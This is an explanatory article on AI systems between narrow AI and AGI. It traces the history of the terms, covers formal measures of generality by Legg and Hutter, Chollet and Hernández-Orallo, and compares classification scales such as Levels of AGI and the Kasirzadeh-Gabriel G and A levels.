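# Intermediate generality in AI: systems between narrow programs and artificial general intelligence

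## Narrow AI, general AI and the systems in between

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that takes intelligence when people do it, such as playing chess, translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. Writers have long sorted these systems into two classes. A narrow AI does one job, or a few closely related ones. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do roughly everything that a person can do by thinking. These classes were adequate while every working system was plainly narrow, but they work badly now that a single program can summarise a contract, check a proof and write the code for a website without having been built specifically for any of those jobs. Such a program does far more than a chess computer, and people disagree about how close it comes to AGI. The range between narrow AI and AGI, called intermediate generality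 here, has no settled name or boundaries.

### Where the terms came from

The founders of AI, in the 1950s and 60s, mostly wanted to build machines with the general intelligence of a human. One of them, Marvin Minsky, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* For the next few decades, the field produced programs for particular jobs. People came to use "AI" for both those programs and the original goal, so the goal no longer had a separate name.

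The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can stand in for a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. He judged them by whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, and said they need not be conscious. He expected real systems to resemble people only roughly and to develop in unexpected forms.

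The phrase spread after it was coined a second time, independently. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he e-mailed friends for a better one. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he credits the suggestion to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he is less sure and says it may have been Peter Voss. The friends also considered "broad AI" and "wide AI". "General intelligence" appealed partly because it echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after settling on the title.

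Before "narrow AI" was contrasted with general AI, the inventor Ray Kurzweil contrasted it with "strong AI". *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes his definition of narrow AI from a Forbes essay: "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". His examples included software that routes e-mail, diagnoses heart disease and lands aeroplanes. In the extract in Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), strong AI meant machine intelligence with the full human range. Later usage kept the restriction to specific tasks but dropped the requirement to equal or exceed human intelligence, so a program that plays only chess now counts as narrow AI whether it plays well or badly.

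### Weak and strong AI

Goertzel objected to the term "strong AI" for two reasons. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed an odd name for a computer that had beaten the world chess champion. Philosophers also already used the term to mean something else.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for example by making psychological hypotheses precise enough to test. He used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind that literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. Searle accepted weak AI but argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. He imagines himself in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching one string of symbols with another. By following the rules, he gives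 answers as good as a native speaker's but still understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The journal printed 27 commentaries with the article, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, and philosophers still debate it.

Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI concerns whether a program understands, not how many things it can do. His main target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. The program could do little else, yet supporters of strong AI held that a program of this kind understood the story. Gubrud's AGI, by contrast, could run a factory or a war without being conscious of either.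 Even a system that did every job in the economy would not affect Searle's argument. Popular accounts often use "strong AI" to mean AGI and "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, but Searle's terms don't have those meanings.

### From Deep Blue to present-day agents

How narrow a system is depends on what it can do without being rebuilt or retrained. Most modern AI systems get their abilities through training. Engineers start with a network that has many adjustable values, called weights, and a computer adjusts these over many examples or practice games until the network's output improves. The trained network is called a model. Transfer is the benefit that training on one task brings to another, just as knowing how to drive a car helps a person drive a van.

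Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, relied mainly on chess knowledge that its engineers wrote by hand and on special chips they built to search through positions. Training contributed little. Deep Blue would have needed a new program to play draughts.

AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself. Training had replaced much of the handwritten knowledge, but AlphaGo was no broader than Deep Blue because it played only Go.

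With AlphaZero, in 2017, DeepMind stopped training on human games. It gave one learning procedure the rules of chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, and the procedure reached a superhuman standard in all three through self-play. MuZero, in 2019, was not given the rules. It had to learn how each game responded to its moves, and it mastered the same three board games along with dozens of Atari video games. In both projects, however, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network was useless at Go. MuZero's learning procedure is therefore fairly general, but each system trained with it is narrow.

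GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, used a single trained model for many kinds of task. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, most of it from the web. A user could type an instruction or a few worked examples, and the model would attempt a translation, a quiz question, a short sum or a news story without any change to its weights. The results were uneven, and GPT-3 could only produce text; it could not look things up or take actions. It is an early example of a general-purpose model, a model trained on broad data that people can use for many purposes, including specialised ones.

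DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, extended this generality from words to actions. One network with one set of weights handled 604 tasks. It played Atari games, captioned pictures, held a conversation and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Gato learned largely by imitating recordings of specialist programs, and on many tasks it did not match them. To teach it a new task, DeepMind generally had to supply demonstrations and train it further.

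Current AI agents combine a general-purpose model with tools. The model can run programs, search the web and edit files, then inspect the result and choose the next step, repeating this process many times. The same agent can repair software and compile a market survey without retraining. However, it usually cannot learn from its work in a lasting way. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it can use a lesson in a later session only if the agent or the software around it has recorded that lesson.

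The division between narrow and general AI works for systems up to MuZero, if it is applied to the trained systems and not to the learning procedure. It does not work for GPT-3 or Gato, which were too versatile to be narrow but nowhere near able to do everything a person can do. GPT-3 only predicts text, but that covers many different tasks, just as a solicitor who works by e-mail does many different things. Gato was not limited to text, since the same weights produced both sentences and the movements of a robot arm.

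### Three classes in place of two

Adding a third class, domain-general AI, between narrow AI and AGI fixes the worst of the problem. Narrow AI is competent at one task or a small set of closely related tasks. Domain-general AI is competent at the varied tasks of one or more fields, but not all fields. AGI, or fully general AI, can do roughly all the cognitive tasks that people can do, though definitions differ on how well it must do them and whether it must be able to learn new ones. A system that could do all of a tax adviser's work, and nothing else, would be domain-general. So would one that was equally competent in tax, programming and translation but not competent in most other fields.

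Psychologists use "domain-general" in nearly the opposite sense. They apply it to abilities that serve every field, such as working memory, as opposed to abilities that serve only one, such as recognising faces. A psychologist who reads "domain-general AI" may well picture something close to AGI.

The difference between a task and an occupation matters whenever someone claims that AI can "do" a job, because a system can be excellent at many of an occupation's tasks and still be unable to hold the job. A task is a single unit of work, such as reconciling one account. An occupation is the bundle of tasks, responsibilities and exceptions for which one person is employed. Besides reconciling accounts, an accountant has to notice when a client's figures look wrong, ask about them tactfully, and sign the result.

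The borders between the three classes are not sharp, and the top class has no natural upper limit. The mathematician Marcus Hutter has described a completely general intelligence, AIXI, but as Goertzel points out in the interview, it would need infinite computing power. Every real mind, including the human mind, is better at some problems than at others. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) dislikes "human-level" as a name for the goal. Computers already multiply large numbers far better than people do, so by the time a machine matches people in every respect, it will be well ahead of them in many. He prefers "human-capable", which means at least as good as people in each major dimension of human intelligence.

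In the same paper, Goertzel argues that language models are still narrow AIs, even though they cover more than any one person knows. He calls them "closed-scope" because they handle the kinds of task for which the internet supplies examples but cannot carry what they have learned into very different contexts. People can, which is why the internet is full of tasks that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago. This is a serious objection, but it concerns transfer rather than breadth, since a system can be very broad and still closed-scope. Goertzel was writing about GPT-4 and its contemporaries in mid-2023, but he expected his diagnosis to hold for later systems of the same kind, which can be tested.

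The objection rests on what Goertzel named the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014, which holds that building a system with human breadth and strong generalisation is a different kind of task from building a narrower one, and that continuing the narrower work will not achieve it. Most of the researchers who have met at the AGI conferences since 2006 have worked on some version of this hypothesis. If it is correct, domain-general systems could keep spreading to new fields without ever becoming AGI; otherwise, they are a stage on the way to it. The three classes are usable in either case because they sort systems by what they can do, without assuming how one class leads to the next.

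### Generality, performance and autonomy

People may call an AI system advanced because of its generality, performance or autonomy. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle. Performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with skilled people. Autonomy is how far it can act without a person directing or checking each step.

The best-known framework for separating performance, generality and autonomy is "Levels of AGI", published in 2023 by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its definitions of performance as the depth of a system's capabilities and generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". Under this definition, generality depends on performance, since a stricter threshold can make the same system less general. *Definitional alignment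 before capability alignment* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, as a feature of how people and the system work together, and that no level requires a particular degree of it.

AlphaGo shows how far performance, generality and autonomy can diverge. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that Morris and colleagues class it as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", meaning that it performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. It had almost no generality. It also had little autonomy, because it only chose the next move, and in the match against Lee a DeepMind employee placed the stones on the board. GPT-3 was broad but not very skilled, and it did nothing until somebody typed. A thermostat runs for years unattended but does only one trivial task. Readers of a headline about a machine that beats doctors at reading a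 scan therefore learn about its performance, but nothing about its generality or autonomy.

Morris and colleagues distinguish several levels of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and propose five levels of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are.

### Names for the middle range

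Others have proposed names for the middle range, with different properties in mind. "Artificial expert intelligence" comes from a 2020 online essay by a writer who disclaimed any expertise in machine learning. It describes a system that is general only across a cluster of related tasks, much as a human expert knows a few fields thoroughly. The main examples were MuZero and GPT-2, though MuZero fits only if one counts the learning procedure instead of the trained networks. The writer returned to the idea in 2026 and distinguished general capability from general function. On this account, current models have general capability because they can do many kinds of thing, but they lack general function as long as a person has to step in when something unforeseen happens. Researchers have not adopted the term, but the writer's complaint that people had no word for systems that already existed was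 fair in 2020.

Sepp Hochreiter, a machine-learning researcher in Linz, revived the term "broad AI" in 2022. He stresses transfer and adaptation. A broad AI applies its skills and knowledge in new situations and needs few examples to learn something new. This definition partly answers Goertzel's complaint about closed scope, but it is so demanding that broad AI becomes hard to distinguish from AGI. Goertzel's friends had once considered "broad AI" as a name for AGI itself.

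Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the term "artificial capable intelligence" in 2023 for systems that can pursue a complicated goal with little supervision. He suggested testing a system by giving it $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million. His proposal adds autonomy and measures success in the real world instead of on an exam. However, the test is a poor measure of breadth. A system that was excellent at selling goods online but bad at everything else might pass, while one with a working knowledge of twenty professions but no business skill would fail.

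## What it means for a system to be more or less general

A system with a working knowledge of twenty professions is clearly more general than one that can only sell goods online, but most comparisons are harder. Counting tasks does not settle them, because the count depends on how someone divides up the work. Translation could be one task, or one for every pair of languages. Researchers have looked for exact definitions. One adds up a system's success over every environment a computer could simulate. Another measures how little practice the system needs to learn something new, and a more recent one is based on whether it fails at easy tasks while passing hard ones. These definitions can rank the same two systems differently.

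### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many informal definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula, in which an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. Chess fits this pattern, and so does a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess.

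The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

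The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. Every extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth. The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. For example, people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but people who set IQ tests would not accept that answer. Because simple environments get more weight, an agent that favors simple explanations scores well on average.

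The formula gives narrow systems low scores, as one would hope. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten this learner repeats whatever has worked best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play terrible chess, but it picks up simple regularities in almost any environment, so its universal intelligence is higher than Deep Blue's.

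Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because showing that a program is the shortest one for a job means ruling out every shorter program. Some shorter programs keep running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness took up this work in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They describe the universal intelligence measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can get closer to the true value with more computation but can never determine how close it is.

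A further difficulty is that the score depends on the choice of programming language. In a language with chess built in as a single command, chess would have a very short description and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for capable agents as long as the language is simple, but they concede they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler ones more weight.

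The weighting also makes the measure a poor guide to the middle range. A program describing a tax adviser's work, including the clients and the tax code, might well need a million bits, so its weight would be a decimal with about 300,000 zeros after the point. An agent could gain or lose the ability to do every human profession without any visible change in its score, as long as it did equally well in the simplest environments. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses.

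### Efficiency in learning new skills

A young child learns faster than an adult but can do much less, so it is hard to say whether the child is as intelligent. Legg and Hutter respond that intelligence must lie in adapting quickly, because solving a hard problem immediately takes experience, while solving it after unlimited attempts may take little more than patience. Their formula partly reflects this, because a slow learner collects less reward.

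In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, defines intelligence entirely as efficient learning. He argues that skill at a task is no evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. People misjudge this because they are used to judging other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using an ability that would have worked on many other subjects. The same inference doesn't hold for a chess program, whose skill Chollet attributes to the intelligence of the engineers who wrote it.

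He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, after allowing for its priors (what it knew before it started), its experience (the practice or data it received) and generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks differ from that experience). *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) restates this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. Suppose two programs with the same priors reach the same standard at a new game, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition, even though they are now equally skilled.

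Chollet also ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalise at all, because its method already covers every situation it can meet. A classifier trained on thousands of pictures of cats and dogs that can label new ones shows local generalisation, or robustness. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, means coping with situations that the developers did not foresee, across a whole category of related tasks. His examples are a car that drives itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation over the tasks that fall within human experience. He ranks "universality" above generality. It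 would cover every task that anyone could practically tackle in the universe, and he does not think it a sensible goal.

Domain-general AI corresponds only loosely to broad generalisation on this scale. A system might handle all of a tax adviser's usual work because it has trained on millions of similar cases, yet fail on a case unlike any of them. Chollet would call such a system robust but not flexible. Goertzel made much the same criticism when he called language models closed-scope.

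The definition is hard to apply because it requires a number for generalisation difficulty. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, point out that Chollet's framework doesn't supply one, and try to provide it. They ask a system to write a small program for each task in a special graphical language, then compare the result with a reference program. A task counts as difficult if its reference program is unlike the nearest ones in the system's training set. This works when the experimenters control the training set, but if a model has trained on much of the web, they can rarely tell how close the nearest example was. Chollet's own approach was to create a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, that are meant to be new to every test-taker and to need only the basic knowledge that people are born with or learn very early.

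*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, accepts this as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. The doubt seems reasonable, since a retired judge who has become slow to learn new things may still be the best person to ask about a difficult case.

### Is a large stock of skills enough?

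A system could be competent at thousands of kinds of task and be unable to learn another. Critics of present-day AI often argue that a collection of skills, however large, is not general intelligence. Their main reason is that work changes, as when Parliament rewrites a tax rule or an opponent in a game tries a strategy that nobody has used before. When people say that a colleague can do something, they assume she will still manage when the details are different. Some kinds of work also leave few records. Psychotherapists rarely publish their sessions, so a system that needs vast numbers of examples may never learn psychotherapy.

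Chollet's version of the argument also applies to tests. He writes that adding tasks to a benchmark only lengthens the list of skills it covers. The benchmark still does not test ability, because the developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare the system for each one.

The reply is that a system with enough skills will rarely need to learn new ones, partly because many apparently new tasks are combinations of familiar ones. Legg and Hutter take a position close to this when they discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Such a table could never exist in practice, but the thought experiment seems to show that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care whether the machine uses a clever algorithm or a table.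 If it succeeds in a huge range of environments, it has the power they set out to define. An employer might well feel the same about a system that can already do nearly everything the firm needs.

How much it matters that a system cannot learn new tasks depends on how those tasks are distributed. Suppose the system cannot handle one task in a thousand without learning. If the tasks are separate customer enquiries, staff can handle those few, and the system is nearly as useful as a fully general one. If the system has to carry out projects of a thousand steps each, and the steps it cannot handle fall at random, about 63% of projects will contain at least one and so require learning.

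How general a system is also depends on whether we count its developers' learning along with its own. Chollet separates situations that are new to the system from situations that are new to both the system and its developers. A company can keep its model's fixed skills up to date for years by retraining it whenever customers bring a new kind of work. The model does not get better at learning, but the company and the model together can take on new work. Anyone who only wants to know what work AI will be able to do next year may not care whether the company or the model did the learning, though the delay and cost of retraining still matter.

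### Evenness across levels of difficulty

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes how capable a system is from how evenly its ability is spread across tasks. In this account, a fully general system solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, which may be low. An assistant that could do every simple task but no hard ones would be completely general but not very capable.

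To calculate the metric, one gives each task a difficulty h and plots ψ(h), the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. M is the area under the curve of h × ψ(h), and it grows as more of the successes lie at the difficult end. Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S. Spread is zero exactly when the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, because 2M then equals Ψ². Any other pattern with the same capability has a larger M, and therefore more spread and less generality.

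Two systems can each solve half of a set of tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10, yet differ in generality. The cut-off system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5 and its M is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. The patchy system solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but its M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. The table also includes an upside-down system, which solves only the harder half of the tasks, and a normalised score from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, which ranges from −1 to 1.

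| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Patchy | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Upside-down | Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

All three systems would get the same average score. The cut-off system counts as more general than the patchy one because it fails only when a task is too hard, whatever the kind of task. The patchy system solves some of the hardest tasks but fails at half of the easiest, so difficulty cannot explain its failures. It may have no grasp of some subjects, or it may be unreliable. A user can trust the cut-off system with any task known to be easy but has to check the patchy system's work every time. People now often call the patchy system's unevenness jaggedness.

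How much a system's scores vary from one test to the next can be a misleading measure of its generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with two imaginary systems that both average 0.625 over six tests. The first gets a middling score on every test, while the second's scores range from perfect to zero. The tests differ in difficulty, and the second system does well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones, as a general system of limited ability should. The first looks more general because its scores are steady, but it gets every question in one subject wrong.

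The researchers also applied the metric to real results from an experiment in which 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters, such as a, d, g, j. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns reached high capability by solving some difficult series, but they failed on simple series with other patterns and were less general than most of the people. On another benchmark, however, a group of simple learning programs had about the same capability as the human participants and higher generality.

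These results depend heavily on how one measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, using two reasonable measures of difficulty, and a different program was the most general under each. The choice of measure matters even more when people and computers take the same test. Multiplying ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a computer, so a computer whose performance looks uneven on a human scale of difficulty could look quite even on another.

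The metric also depends on which tasks are in the set. If every task were a chess problem, Deep Blue might come close to a perfect score for generality. Evenness therefore cannot replace breadth, and it is most informative when the tasks vary widely, since it then shows whether a good average hides large gaps.

### The objection that nothing is general

Some researchers think that looking for a measure of generality is a mistake because no system, human or artificial, is general. They often cite the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. The same idea applies to a program that sees a light come on twice and has to predict whether it will come on a third time. Of all possible sequences that begin with on, on,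 half continue with on and half with off. If every sequence is equally likely, no method of prediction can beat a coin toss, however many flashes the program has seen.

The theorem is sound, but not all possible problems are equally common in the real world. For example, lights that have stayed on tend to stay on. Legg and Hutter note that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they give simple environments more weight. Chollet similarly argues that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so the tasks that matter in it are far from a uniform sample of all possible tasks. The theorem therefore allows a method that is good at everything people have reason to do, even though it rules out one that is better than others at every possible task.

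Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, defines an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Machines can already learn things that people apparently cannot, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or telling a person's age from a picture of the retina. He concludes that humans are not general intelligences, and that an AI that only matched them would not be an AGI. He also borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a surgeon could randomly shuffle the million or so fibres of an infant's optic nerve, the brain would never learn to see properly, although the signals would contain the same information. Yampolskiy also claims, mistakenly, that an AI could escape the no free lunch theorem by storing many algorithms and choosing between them. A program that does this is itself an algorithm, so the theorem still applies to it.

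The rest of his argument is valid, but it depends entirely on an unusually strict definition. Under the usual definition, which is based on what people can do, people qualify automatically. He says himself that his definition makes AGI the same as superintelligence. He uses a separate term, "human-level artificial intelligence", for a machine that only matches people.

LeCun also co-authored the most recent version of the objection, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They start from the premise that evolution fitted people for a limited set of tasks and that people overlook their weaknesses at others. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only because other humans are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer can beat him easily. Their second premise is that resources are finite. If a system divides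 a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task falls towards zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do those better. They conclude that one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry.

Goldfeder and colleagues also require any goal for AI research to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and find that none of the well-known definitions of AGI meets all three requirements. Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because they use "general" for something that covers only human tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a replacement. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they cannot do. It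 would be measured by how quickly it acquires new skills.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied to LeCun's view in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argued that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On his account, nobody claims that people do well in every computable environment, but the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that brains never have enough of these, and that within their limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

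Hassabis is right about the confusion, but his standard is too easy to meet. Given unlimited time and memory, a crude program that tried every possible solution could also learn a great deal, and nobody would call it a general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues set a standard that is too hard to meet, since a tiny fraction of all possible problems may include every problem that anyone will ever want to solve. The argument about energy has the same weakness, because human work consists of a finite number of tasks, many of which share skills such as reading and arithmetic. Specialists may still beat generalists in practice, but reasoning about an infinite number of tasks is not enough to prove that they do.

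The charge of inconsistency holds only if "general" means "without any limit", and people don't use the word that way. A general practitioner is called general because she treats most of the complaints patients bring to her, even though she doesn't treat animals. Using human tasks as the yardstick does make humans general by definition, but the yardstick can still be useful. The metre was once defined as the length of a particular metal bar, and the bar was still useful for measuring other things. Superhuman adaptable intelligence is also broader in scope than most definitions of AGI, because it has to be able to learn everything people can do, to a higher standard than theirs.

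### General relative to what

A claim about generality needs to specify a set of tasks and how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter use every computable environment and give the most weight to the simplest. Chollet uses the tasks within human experience, and Goldfeder and colleagues use those that are useful, but leave others to define "useful". For questions about work and the economy, the natural set is the tasks that people are paid to do, perhaps weighted by the hours they spend on them. That set changes over time, partly because of AI.

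The claim also needs a standard of success, because a system that can draft a contract well enough for a student exercise may not be able to draft one that a client could sign. It needs a description of the help the system gets as well, because a search engine, a week of practice or retraining can greatly increase the number of tasks the system completes.

These choices can change which of two systems ranks as more general. One system might do the routine work of twenty professions but learn nothing new, while another starts with few skills but can learn an unfamiliar job from ten examples. The first is far more general if the test covers today's tasks and allows no practice, but the second is more general if the test consists of jobs that do not exist yet and allows ten examples of each.

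## Scales of generality and how they sort real systems

Several researchers have turned these choices into scales with named levels, and the European Union has put a version of one into law. All of the scales separate a chess program from a chatbot. They differ in where they place systems in between, such as a driverless taxi, and in how close to the top they place the newest general-purpose models.

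### Levels of AGI

"Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems on a grid, with rows for levels of performance and two columns for generality. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. General systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

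| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
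| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent writers. A general system's level is the standard it reaches at most cognitive tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so it ranked as Emerging overall.

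The classification depends heavily on the word "most", but Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share of tasks it means. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people are not consistent across all tasks either. They also did not publish a list of tasks. Google DeepMind has since begun to fill this gap with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. It finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Placing a general system on the grid therefore remains a matter of judgement.

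The grid still helps explain why people who agree about what a system can do may disagree about whether it is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues match that definition to the Emerging level. They match Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, to Competent. They match the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to Exceptional, three rows above Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition.

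The two columns sort systems less well than the rows do. Morris and colleagues think a car able to drive itself anywhere would probably be narrow AI at level 4 or 5, the same category as AlphaGo or AlphaZero. Yet driving involves reading signs, guessing what a cyclist will do and obeying a police officer's hand signals, while AlphaGo only chooses moves on a board. Domain-general AI has no column of its own, so a system that could do all of a tax adviser's work and nothing else would presumably be classed as narrow, along with chess programs.

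### Five steps above zero

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know the degree. Their scale runs from G.0 to G.5:

- G.0: the system cannot perform a task in any domain.
- G.1: it masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer that ability even to a close relative.
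- G.2: it masters a set of closely related tasks with a common structure and kind of objective, such as board games.
- G.3: it works successfully in several domains that call for different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity.
- G.4: it works successfully in most domains of human thought.
- G.5: it can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's driverless car at G.2, because driving and navigation involve several tasks. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3 because it can look up information, give advice and translate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model from Anthropic, is also at G.3, even though they assess it with tools that let it operate a computer.

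Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy separately, from A.0 to A.5, and the order of the systems changes. Waymo ranks highest, at A.4, because it drives without human control and only occasionally asks for help. ChatGPT-3.5 ranks lowest, at A.2, because it needs a person to start each task and check the result. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get A.3. AlphaGo's grade is generous, since it could not decide when to play or even place its own stones. They give it credit for choosing its moves without oversight.

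The G scale separates a driverless car from a Go program, but it has its own problems. G.1 and G.2 require mastery, while G.3 only requires a system to operate successfully, with no stated standard for success. A car must therefore be very good at driving to reach G.2, while a chatbot that is mediocre at five different things can reach G.3. G.3 is also very wide. It includes a chatbot from 2022 and could include a system with a working knowledge of twenty professions, as long as those made up less than half of all domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not list the domains, so the border between G.3 and G.4 depends on how someone counts them.

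### AGI as a combination of three properties

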